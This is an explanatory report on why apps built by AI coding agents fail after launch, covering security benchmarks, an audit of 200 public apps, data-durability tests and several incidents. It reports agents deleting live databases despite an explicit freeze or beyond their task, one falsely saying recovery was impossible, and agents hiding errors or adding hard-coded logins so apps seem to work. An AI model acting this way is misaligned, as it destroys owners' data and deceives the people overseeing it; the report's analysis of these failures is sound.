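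This explanation fits the extremes of the table better than the middle. Agents chose the right data to withhold in only one of 144 attempts and the right addresses to refuse in only three of 126, and a reminder to write secure code barely helped with either. But they got access control right in 18.3% of attempts, about as often as deserialization, where the protection can be as simple as choosing a safer setting. Existing projects often contain permission checks that an agent can copy, which may have helped.

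Code injection, in which attackers run their own program code, also fits the pattern poorly. Agents prevented it in only 4.9% of attempts, although the danger is often visible where a program runs a user's text. The rates in the bottom two rows are based on just 15 vulnerabilities, so a different selection could have changed them noticeably.

### SusVibes

An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, found a similar difference between working and secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 186 tasks, in which agents added features to large Python projects. Human programmers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability and later repaired it.

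Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a harness called SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks but working and secure code for only 11.8%. The highest rate of working and secure code was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness. The models were given a light reminder to consider security, which the main LSCBench runs did not include.

Some flaws were subtle. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Its version worked but returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could learn which usernames existed by timing the responses.

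SusVibes tested models from 2025. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* later reported results for newer models on a 200-task version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 62.6% of tasks and secure code for 17.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73.7% and 13.4%. Endor Labs sells security products and so benefits from concern about AI-written code, but LSCBench shows a similar pattern in even newer models.

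### An audit of 200 public applications

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose for their security risks. Deng and colleagues examined whole applications that people had built with AI agents and put online, which is closer to what the clinic owner would do. They found these applications by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces left by the tools Claude Code and Lovable.

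| Filter | Applications left |
|---|---|
| Code with traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Enough documentation, code and history to suggest real use | 38,078 |
| AI started the project and made at least 90% of the changes | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Open to the public | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application in the sample twice, with different security guidance each time. The 800 resulting reports described 11,150 possible vulnerabilities. Merging duplicates reduced these to 2,125.

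Another agent then traced how an attacker could exploit each candidate and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both considered exploitable.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether the process missed much. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new. On a practice application with a known list of vulnerabilities, the process found 95.7% of them.

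Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the affected applications typically had six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The 91% figure has a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way, but it counts even minor vulnerabilities such as inadequate logging, so the results for particular types are more useful to the clinic owner.

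Broken access control was the most common type of flaw, affecting 64.0% of the applications. Injection flaws affected 54.0%, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. About three-quarters of the access control flaws were in backend code, where someone trying out the app would not see them. One affected application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

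Small applications can also be unsafe. Applications with at most 5,000 lines of code had two vulnerabilities on average, compared with about 12 for those with more than 20,000 lines, but the small ones had almost four times as many per line of code.

### Eight ways the vulnerabilities arose

Deng and colleagues examined the code and history behind every vulnerability and sorted the causes into eight failure modes, which they grouped into three classes. In a memory defect, the agent loses track of a security requirement that came up earlier. In an objective defect, the agent puts an immediate goal ahead of security. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user fails to recognise what security requires.

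| Class | Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | A new key check protects new functions but not 11 older ones |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | The login goes online without its password check |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | The app "encrypts" login tokens with Base64, which anyone can reverse |
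| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | The agent gets round a login error by adding a login with a fixed password |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays outside text without making it harmless |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The user publishes a backup of the database along with the code |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist |
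| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The project's instructions ask for a secret key protected by a simple letter-shifting cipher |

The missing password check shows how an unfinished program can look finished. The code receives an email address and a password, looks up the account with that address, and logs the person in. A comment in the code is a reminder to verify the password once the database can store it. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knows a user's email address can log in as that user. An owner who tests the page with the correct password would see nothing wrong.

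A request may leave out a security rule that applies when a program writes a response from an outside service into a web page. The program should first convert special characters in the response so that the browser displays them as ordinary text. Otherwise, if the response contains code, the visitor's browser runs it, and the code can act with the visitor's access to the site. When the response is harmless, the page works without this conversion.

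Only some of the eight failure modes involve a specification gap. The agent that wrote the reminder about passwords had inferred the requirement but failed to meet it, so the missing check is an ordinary bug that a more complete request might not have prevented. Hidden security rules are a specification gap in the full sense, because the user did not state the requirement and nothing indicates that the agent inferred it.

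The 55.5% figure for hidden security rules is probably too high, however, because it may include flaws with other causes. Deng and colleagues had to work from the code, its history and its comments, which seldom include the user's prompts. They note that they could identify an insecure instruction only if the project had preserved it. Otherwise, the flaw may look as though the agent overlooked a rule. The other modes also tend to leave traces, such as a comment about a demo, and when those are missing, the flaw may look as though nobody considered the rule.

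The audit is also limited to open-source projects, which may differ from private business applications in either direction, and to two tools, although the main findings were similar for both. Claude Code audited applications it had helped write and could have missed its own characteristic mistakes, which is one reason the researchers added a second auditor and human checks.

The models that wrote these applications are also older than today's, but the findings are still relevant. When Deng and colleagues had newer models repeat 70 of the original tasks, the models reintroduced the same kinds of vulnerability in about a quarter of runs.

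### Human programmers and unrequested security

Programmers were leaving out unrequested security long before coding agents existed. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues showed this in experiments on password storage. A secure website stores only a scrambled form of each password, designed so that a thief who copies the database cannot easily recover the original. Registration and login work the same whether or not the passwords are scrambled, so a customer is no more likely to notice this requirement than the clinic's row-level rules.

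In "Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?" (2017), 20 computer science students built the registration feature of a social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely. The other half got no such instruction, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The same thing happened in a larger experiment with students the following year.

Many of these students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. For a study published in 2019, Naiakshina and colleagues therefore hired 43 freelance programmers online, who believed the job was real. Roughly half received instructions that did not mention secure storage. Eighteen of the 43 first delivered a system that stored passwords as plain text, and 15 of those 18 had received those instructions.

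The researchers then asked the 18 to store the passwords securely. Even so, eight of the 43 freelancers ended up using Base64, the same reversible encoding that one of the audited applications used for its login tokens. Besides not being asked at first, some of them evidently didn't know how to store passwords securely.

In a further study in 2020, programmers employed by German companies did better than the students and the freelancers, but telling them to store the passwords securely still made a significant difference.

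These experiments tested one well-known requirement on fairly small groups, but they show that people also tend to omit security when a request doesn't mention it. They don't show whether agents omit it more often. SusVibes and LSCBench don't show this either, because they include only cases where the original code was vulnerable. The programmers who wrote that code would therefore score zero on security, so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time is not necessarily worse at security than they are.

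The audit has no comparison group of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64.0% of their sample, compared with 3.74% of applications in figures from OWASP, an organisation that collects data on web security. But they warn that the two figures cover different applications and come from different methods, so the difference is weak evidence about AI.

The clinic owner might otherwise have hired a cheap freelancer, who could easily have left out the same protection. An established software company would probably have done better, partly because its programmers know more and partly because a colleague often reviews their code before customers use it. The owner can put the agent's code online without that review.

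## Keeping data safe and correct

The app and the agent that maintains it can lose or corrupt the clinic's records, even if no stranger gains access to them. The request "save the bookings" contains at least six requirements.

| Requirement | What can happen at the clinic without it |
|---|---|
| The app stores bookings on a server, not only in one browser | A client books on a phone, and the receptionist's calendar stays empty |
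| Related changes happen together or not at all | The server restarts while a client is moving an appointment, and the client loses the old time without getting the new one |
| Simultaneous changes cannot conflict | Two clients get the same slot |
| Changes to the database's structure keep the old records | An update adds a field for mobile numbers and erases the existing phone numbers |
| Somebody has restored a backup at least once | The clinic needs its backup and finds that the file is empty |
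| Testing and real use have separate databases | The agent clears out its test bookings and deletes the real ones too |

An app that fails all six can still look fine to the owner. A browser can keep data on one computer for months, so the owner can make a booking, close the app and find the booking there the next morning.

### Two clients and one slot

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last free slot on Tuesday. The app checks whether the slot is free and writes the booking 50 milliseconds later.

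| Time | Ana's request | Ben's request | Bookings for the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | finds the slot free | | 0 |
| 20 ms | | finds the slot free | 0 |
| 50 ms | writes Ana's booking | | 1 |
| 70 ms | | writes Ben's booking | 2 |

Both clients see a confirmation. Ben's check was correct at 20 milliseconds but out of date by the time the app wrote his booking.

An owner testing alone never sees this. One person makes a booking, waits for the confirmation and only then tries another, and by that time the app correctly refuses. Real clients are less orderly. Suppose the clinic releases a popular slot every Monday, and 30 clients press the button at random moments in the next 10 seconds. The slot sells twice if the second press comes within 50 milliseconds of the first, and the chance of that is

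1 − (1 − 0.05/10)³⁰ ≈ 14%

The clinic would double-book that slot about once every seven weeks.

The simplest protection is a uniqueness rule in the database, such as

UNIQUE (doctor, start_time)

The database then rejects a second row with the same doctor and start time, whatever the app's earlier check found. Ben's write fails at 70 milliseconds, and the app can tell him that the slot is taken. The agent has to write that message too, or Ben may see a confusing error page.

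This rule doesn't suit every clinic. An hour-long appointment at 10:00 and a half-hour one at 10:30 have different start times, so the database accepts both even though they overlap. If the app keeps cancelled bookings in the same table, the rule also stops anyone from rebooking a cancelled slot. An agent can write a more elaborate rule for either case, but only if it knows how the clinic works.

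Another protection uses a transaction, which groups several database operations so that either all of them take effect or none does. A transaction alone is not enough, because under the usual settings of many databases, Ana's and Ben's transactions can both read the slot as free before either writes. The app must also lock the slot during Ana's transaction, so that Ben's check waits until her transaction finishes and then shows the slot as taken.

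### Half-finished writes

Transactions matter most when an app stops partway through a set of related writes. Moving an appointment, for example, takes one write to free the old slot and another to fill the new one, and a server can restart between them.

In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) measured how well AI-written code copes with such interruptions. They gave ten models 24 everyday backend tasks, such as transferring money or storing an uploaded file, and collected 9,100 solutions. They crashed the working programs just before database, file and email operations, then ran them again as an operator would after a failed job.

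In one solution, a shop refunds an order of 50 by adding 50 to the customer's credit and then marking the order as refunded. If the server stops between these steps, the result depends on a setting outside the code. In its default mode, Python's sqlite3 library automatically opens a transaction, so the crash undoes the credit and running the refund again refunds the customer only once. In autocommit mode, the database saves each step immediately. The credit remains after the crash but the order still counts as paid, so running the refund again raises the credit to 100.

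Of the working database programs that never left half-finished data in the default mode, 54% left it in autocommit mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Django uses autocommit by default. The clinic's page probably faces a similar risk, because it sends each change to its hosted database as a separate request.

About 12% of the working database programs used a Python construction that looks like a transaction but does not open one in autocommit mode, a problem a reviewer could easily miss. Of those programs, 73% were safe only because autocommit is off by default.

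Even in the default mode, 39% of all working programs left half-finished data when the prompt didn't mention crashes. The rate was 8% for tasks that used only a database and 60% for tasks that also sent an email or changed a file. A transaction can't undo a sent email. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

One added sentence asking for data to stay consistent after a crash helped every model. Telling the models only that the code would "run in production" helped much less. In autocommit mode, this lowered the unsafe share of database code from 78% to 73% for six smaller models and from 54% to 43% for four mostly larger ones. As with security, the stronger models could often write safe code but did so only when asked.

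### An update that drops a column

An update can destroy records without any crash:

1. The clinic's table of clients has a column called "phone", which contains 400 numbers.
2. The owner asks for separate mobile and landline numbers.
3. The agent removes the old column from the test database, adds two new ones and fills them in for three invented clients.
4. The owner opens an invented client's page, sees both numbers and publishes the update.
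5. The publishing tool makes the same change to the live database, and the 400 numbers disappear.

A safe update would add the new columns, copy the old numbers across, check that all 400 had arrived and only later remove the old column. The owner could not tell the two updates apart by testing, because the test database held no old numbers worth keeping.

Some platforms now try to catch updates that could delete data. According to Replit, whose AI agent builds and hosts applications, publishing an update applies structural changes from the test database to the live one. The platform flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. It also lets users try the app on a temporary, already updated copy of the live database. But if a user renames a column, the platform deletes the column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename, and an owner who doesn't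 know what a column is could easily give the wrong answer.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, attributes most of the data loss caused by agents to commands that change a database's structure. Some of these commands force the database to match the code and delete whatever no longer fits. They are meant for test databases but also work on live ones. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma, a database tool, but also admitted that older versions had suggested wiping the whole database when it reached a state they couldn't manage.

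Crashes are a further danger. Mahmud and colleagues asked models to add a column to an existing table and fill it in. Python's library does not automatically open a transaction for such a change, and 98% of the smaller models' working programs for this task were unsafe.

### How much researchers have measured

Researchers have measured durability far less than security. Mahmud and colleagues know of no earlier study that crashed AI-written application code, ran it again, and examined what the second run left behind. Their tests cover single functions with one user at a time, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI-built apps allow double bookings. Rates of harmful structural changes or unusable backups in such apps are also hard to find.

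The closest evidence from whole applications is qualitative. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One was data management errors. For example, an agent updating a ticket with two identification numbers used the wrong one. DAPLab also found that agents repeatedly suppressed error messages so that an app appeared to work. If the clinic's app did this when a booking failed to save, the client would see a confirmation but the clinic would have no record of the booking.

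### The Replit database loss

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which contained records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. SaaStr's own account describes repeated instructions during a code freeze, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the freeze covered actions as well as code, so it clearly ruled out deleting data. The agent still ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

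The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the records were real but the app was still a demo, and Lemkin estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced three changes: automatic separation of test and live databases, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its recovery documentation. Today the agent can read a copy of the live data but can change only the test database. Users on the Core plan can restore the live database to any point in the previous seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page.

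Only part of this incident was a specification gap.

| Fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| The agent made changes during the freeze | Disobedience, because the instruction was explicit and repeated |
| Testing and real use shared one database | Specification gap, because SaaStr needed two databases and did not know it had only one |
| The agent denied that recovery was possible | A false statement about the platform |

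SaaStr writes that "we never thought" the test and production databases would be the same. This gap turned the agent's disobedience into a serious loss. With a separate test database, the same commands would probably have destroyed only replaceable records. Clearer wording would probably not have prevented the deletion, because eleven warnings had already failed. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases protect data better because they don't depend on the agent's obedience.

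### Losses in 2026

The table lists three other cases from 2026 in which agents deleted live databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises two of them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records the third.

| Case | The agent's task | What the agent did | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, February | move the site's infrastructure | ran a delete command with an out-of-date record of the setup, which removed the live database and its automatic backups | a day later, from a copy that Amazon's support staff held |
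| PocketOS, April | do a routine job in the test environment | ran into mismatched credentials and, without being asked, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database and its backups | from the hosting company's own backups |
| A personal project, July | repair the database's structure | gave a tool the live database's address in place of a disposable one, and the tool dropped all 22 tables | the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content |

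In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that car rental firms using the company's software had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on the Saturday after the deletion. His newest usable backup was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting company Railway's side of the story. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that it did not make the choice obvious. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, and after the incident it added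 the same delay to deletions requested by other programs. It also recovered the data, which Crane did not yet know when he wrote.

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules. The agent later quoted one that forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume clearly goes against the purpose of that rule, but not its wording. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with what happened.

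DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both recovered data from copies that the agent could not reach. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents destroyed backups that they could reach. Six small open-weight models did maintenance on an invented shop's databases, across nine database systems. One request listed the five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove anything else. The list left out a backup of the orders stored beside the original. Agents permanently destroyed protected data in 392 trials under the systems' standard settings, and in 215 of these the only loss was that backup. An owner who writes such a list would almost certainly want to keep the backup.

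Tightening permissions as the makers recommended stopped agents from deleting whole tables, but usually still let them delete rows. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it barely reduced the loss of original records. Backups were more effective. When Kaya and colleagues used a script to apply 22 standard mistakes to four systems, the makers' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected rows.

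Those tests included restoring the data, a step that owners can easily skip. One of the three kinds of backup Railway recommends for its databases is an exported copy, which users can store elsewhere and restore on another machine to check that it works. The clinic could do this once before opening the app to clients, and count the bookings to confirm that they all came back.

### UnderSpecBench

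In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle vague requests for work on running systems. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service or shortening the time a system keeps its logs. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

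The wording of each task varies in three ways. The intended action has four levels of clarity, and so does the target, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. The possible damage has two levels, contained or far-reaching. This gives 32 versions of each task (4 × 4 × 2), or 2,208 prompts in total. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

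After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. It records whether the agent did the intended job, whether it touched the wrong object and whether it went beyond the necessary scope, for example by using too broad a command. The table gives percentages of all runs, and a single run could include both mistakes.

| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Wrong target | Too broad | Either mistake | Asked a question |
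|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

The agents made at least one of these mistakes in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks safely but also made the most mistakes, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

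An unclear target did the most harm. Among the runs in which agents acted, the share that did only what was intended fell from 67.9% with an exact name to 8.6% with the vaguest wording, while the share that touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. When a phrase fits several objects, even a careful engineer could only guess which one was meant, and would usually ask first. The agents still acted in about 60% of those runs. Unclear intentions did less harm, lowering the share that did only what was intended from 50.9% to 29.4%.

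Agents acted about as often when the damage could spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They also went beyond the necessary scope most often on systems where one change affects many users. They did so in 77.2% of runs that involved infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8% of those that involved deployment and traffic, compared with at most 37.6% in any other area.

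The benchmark's models are older or smaller than today's best, and its environments are simplified. The agents also ran without asking permission for each action, whereas many products ask by default. But permission prompts may protect users less than they appear to. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of them.

Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact object they want changed, which takes little effort and addresses the worst problem in their results. But a clinic owner who asks the agent to "clear out the old bookings" can't follow that advice without knowing that the app has a test database as well as a live one.

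## Why the failures appear after deployment

Most faults in an AI-built app already exist when the owner approves it. They stay hidden because the owner tries the app under conditions that don't trigger them.

An owner who can't read code can judge an app only by using it. The clinic owner opens the screens on one computer, logs in as the owner, enters three invented clients and tries each button a few times. Nobody else knows the app's address, so there are no other users and nobody is trying to misuse it. No server fails during the trial, which takes less than an hour.

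Publishing the app exposes it to strangers, attackers, simultaneous use, more data, the passage of time and outages. Each of the clinic's unstated requirements matters only under one or more of these conditions.

| Unstated requirement | Condition that exposes a failure | What the clinic first notices |
|---|---|---|
| Clients see only their own records | A stranger sends the database an altered request | Nothing, until somebody reports it |
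| One slot never goes to two clients | Two clients press the button at the same moment | Two people arrive for one appointment |
| Every client gets a confirmation | Bookings pass the email service's limit of a hundred messages a day | Complaints from clients who booked in the evening |
| Bookings survive an update | The database changes after real clients have booked | Missing records |
| Moving an appointment happens completely or not at all | The server restarts halfway through | A client who has lost both times |
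| The backup works | The clinic loses data, perhaps years later | An empty file |
| Nobody can fill the calendar with false bookings | An attacker runs a script overnight | A full calendar and an empty waiting room |

Most of the other failures at least annoy a client, but a leak of records doesn't disrupt the clinic's work, so the owner may never learn of it.

### The appearance of a finished app

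People who can read code also find a polished demo persuasive. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building prototypes with AI. When they gave the AI a general description, it often added attractive features nobody had requested, and the result seemed close to a first release. The requirements it generated looked well structured but often left out security, performance and reliability.

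One of their prototypes was a tool for analysing code. Its dashboard and other parts came together quickly and each worked well on its own, but the analysis results failed to display correctly. Each time they asked the AI to fix this, it added hundreds of lines of code without solving the problem. They finally found a simple mismatch between the frontend and the backend by reading the code themselves, which a clinic owner could not have done.

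Waseem and colleagues also ran an automated security scanner on seven early prototypes. It reported 970 possible problems, 801 of them high-severity. Scanners raise false alarms, so the number of real flaws may be much lower, but nobody would have found any of them by looking at the dashboard.

### What fifty trials can reveal

Suppose the app fails in one session out of every thousand, perhaps because it can't handle a rare combination of choices. If the owner's trials resemble ordinary sessions, the chance that 50 of them all miss the fault is

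(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A fault that affects one session in 1,000 can be expected to cause 20 failures by the time clients have used the app 20,000 times. The owner would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. Fifty trials without a problem are good evidence only against faults that affect more than about 6% of sessions.

Some faults need a condition that the owner's trials never include.

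| Fault | Chance of appearing in one trial by the owner | Chance that 50 trials miss it | Expected failures in 20,000 live sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects one session in 100 | 0.01 | 61% | 200 |
| Affects one session in 1,000 | 0.001 | 95% | 20 |
| Affects one live session in 1,000, but only when two clients act at once | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Appears only when an attacker looks for it | 0 | 100% | Depends on whether an attacker comes |

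More trials would help the owner find the faults in the first two rows, but pressing the button even 5,000 times would never reveal the other two. To find those, the owner would have to change the trial, for example by asking a friend to book the same slot at the same moment on another phone.

The expected number of failures is also a poor measure of the danger from attackers, who search for faults that clients would find only by accident. A single successful request may return every record in the database. The same fault becomes more harmful as the app gains clients. It exposes three invented clients on the first day but might expose 4,000 real ones two years later.

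### Errors that the app hides

A test can also fail without the owner noticing, because agents sometimes suppress errors, as DAPLab found in its tests of Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit.

In one example, a journal app had a button for summarising the day's entry. The button needed a key to an outside AI service, but the agent put in a placeholder without asking the user for a real one. The request failed, and the app displayed a ready-made sentence beginning "Today was a good day". An owner who tested the button with a cheerful entry could easily have mistaken the sentence for a real summary.

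In another example from the journal app, the error message went to the browser's developer console, which few non-programmers open. The screen kept showing "Generating…", so the user could not tell a slow summary from a failed one.

DAPLab names error handling and business logic as the most serious and common problems. Business logic covers rules for things such as prices and permissions. In one of DAPLab's examples, a shop takes 10% off any order over $40. An agent might instead take 10% off each item that costs more than $40.

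| Order | Correct discount | Discount in the faulty app |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $50 | $5 | $5 |
| Two items at $30 each | $6 | $0 |

An owner who tests the shop with one expensive item sees the right price. The owner had stated this rule, so the fault is an ordinary bug rather than a specification gap, but it is just as easy to miss in a short trial.

DAPLab ran its tests in November 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two of the tools. The tools have since changed and now run on stronger models, so these errors may be less common. The study also gives no failure rates to compare with newer tests. It is better evidence that an app can hide its errors from its owner than of how often this happens today.

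### Moltbook

A serious leak was discovered in Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, three days after its launch. Matt Schlicht created the site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that examined the site, gives the times of each discovery and repair.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
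|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | Moltbook opens to the public |
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts the site's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents' access keys and users' email addresses |
| 23:29 | A first repair closes three tables |
| 1 February, 00:13 | A second repair closes four more, including private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
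| 00:44 | A third repair blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, one of them with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | A final repair closes the remaining tables |

Wiz's researchers browsed Moltbook like ordinary visitors and within minutes found the database's public key in the code that the site sent to every browser. Like many of the sites behind CVE-2025-48757, Moltbook had no row-level security, so the key gave access to the whole database. This exposed about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million access keys that would have let a stranger take over any agent's account. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

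Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and that AI had implemented his vision for the technical architecture. He evidently thought the architecture was sound enough to launch. Wiz doesn't report whether he asked the AI for access rules, so the fault could be a specification gap or an ordinary bug.

The site's users also wrongly assumed that messages between agents were private, and some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone who read those messages could have spent money on a service unrelated to Moltbook.

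Nothing in the site's visible behaviour suggested a problem. Andrej Karpathy, who had coined the term vibe coding a year earlier, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". The repairs also show how hard it is to judge a fix from the outside, since the site kept working after each one and only further attempts to break in revealed the remaining vulnerabilities.

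Public use exposed a second omission. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so a simple script could create millions of agents. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A trial with a handful of agents would have given Schlicht no reason to think about such a limit.

### The Red Access survey

The builders of many exposed apps never intended them for the public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported a survey by Red Access, an Israeli security company. The company had been studying, for its customers, how employees use AI without authorisation. It found 380,000 publicly accessible web pages, apps and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data.

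Finding the apps took no special skill. By default, the four companies host users' apps on the companies' own web domains. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, Red Access found thousands of apps almost immediately by searching Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms.

Axios confirmed several cases itself, including an app with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and one with a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations. Red Access also found a hospital app that contained summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and another app that contained conversations with patients at a children's care facility.

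The survey provides little direct evidence of what the builders believed. Many of the apps were internal tools, whose builders probably never pictured an outside visitor. Red Access reported that some platforms made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, said that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about access roles.

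The platforms objected that a public app is not necessarily a leak. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and Replit said users can change an app's privacy setting with one click. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. These are reasonable objections to the figure of 380,000, but they don't explain why the hospital's records were exposed.

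It is unclear how long these apps had been exposed because their launch dates are not available. Red Access gave Axios its findings on a Monday, and by Wednesday, after the companies had heard about them, some of the apps were no longer accessible.

### Scans since September 2026

Four more security companies have published scans since September. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) describes UpGuard's scan of sites that use Supabase, some of them built with AI. *Lovable-Apps* (KIberblick, 2026) covers an examination of Lovable projects by the Hamburg company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt. *Grok Build* (KIberblick, 2026) covers Claroc's scan of apps built with Grok. *Your Entire CRM Is Exposed Within One Google Search* (Melzer, 2026) reports Pluto Security's own search for sites built inside ChatGPT.

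| Company | What it examined | Open without a login | Evidence of private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, September | About 300,000 web domains with signs of Supabase | 16,326 databases | Table structures suggested personal data in more than half |
| Crissy Field, November | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 sites sent database records to any visitor | 7,403 of these sent email addresses |
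| Claroc, November | 37,571 live Grok apps | 35,578 apps | About one in ten held internal or personal data, and about 2% were serious cases |
| Pluto Security, November | 16,666 ChatGPT sites | 12,830 sites | Staff confirmed exposures at 27 organisations by hand |

Counts of open sites overstate the problem, because many sites should be open. The clinic's booking page has to load for anyone, and most of the open Grok apps were harmless games, calculators and landing pages. Crissy Field warns that its 7,403 sites are not a confirmed count of leaks, since some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data.

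The samples are also unrepresentative. Pluto looked for sites in web archives, public code and search engines, where links to public sites tend to appear, so 77% is probably well above the share of all ChatGPT sites that are open. These companies also gain customers when people worry about AI-built apps. But the confirmed cases are serious even without a reliable rate. UpGuard found a parking service that exposed more than 100,000 customers' details, including number plates and visit histories, and Claroc found an intensive care briefing with a patient's laboratory results.

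### What the builders probably believed

ChatGPT sites are private by default, so someone must have changed the setting on the 12,830 that Pluto could read. According to Melzer, builders make a site public so that a colleague or client can see a dashboard. The builder confirms that the colleague can open the page, but nobody checks whether strangers can open it too.

Grok's apps are also private until somebody shares them. When Claroc tried publishing one from a paid account, Grok had already selected "Anyone with the link". A builder could take this to mean only the people they send the link to, but links also reach archives and search engines. Grok's maker SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, disputed Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process, according to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026). The company also took down 24 internal apps built by employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X, so people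 who work at technology companies made the mistake too.

A builder can even test for privacy and get the wrong answer. Melzer found that many homemade login screens protect nothing:

1. A visitor opens the page.
2. The browser downloads the page's code, which includes all the data.
3. The page displays a login form and hides the data behind it.
4. The visitor enters a wrong password, and the page refuses access.
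5. The visitor opens the downloaded code and reads the data there.

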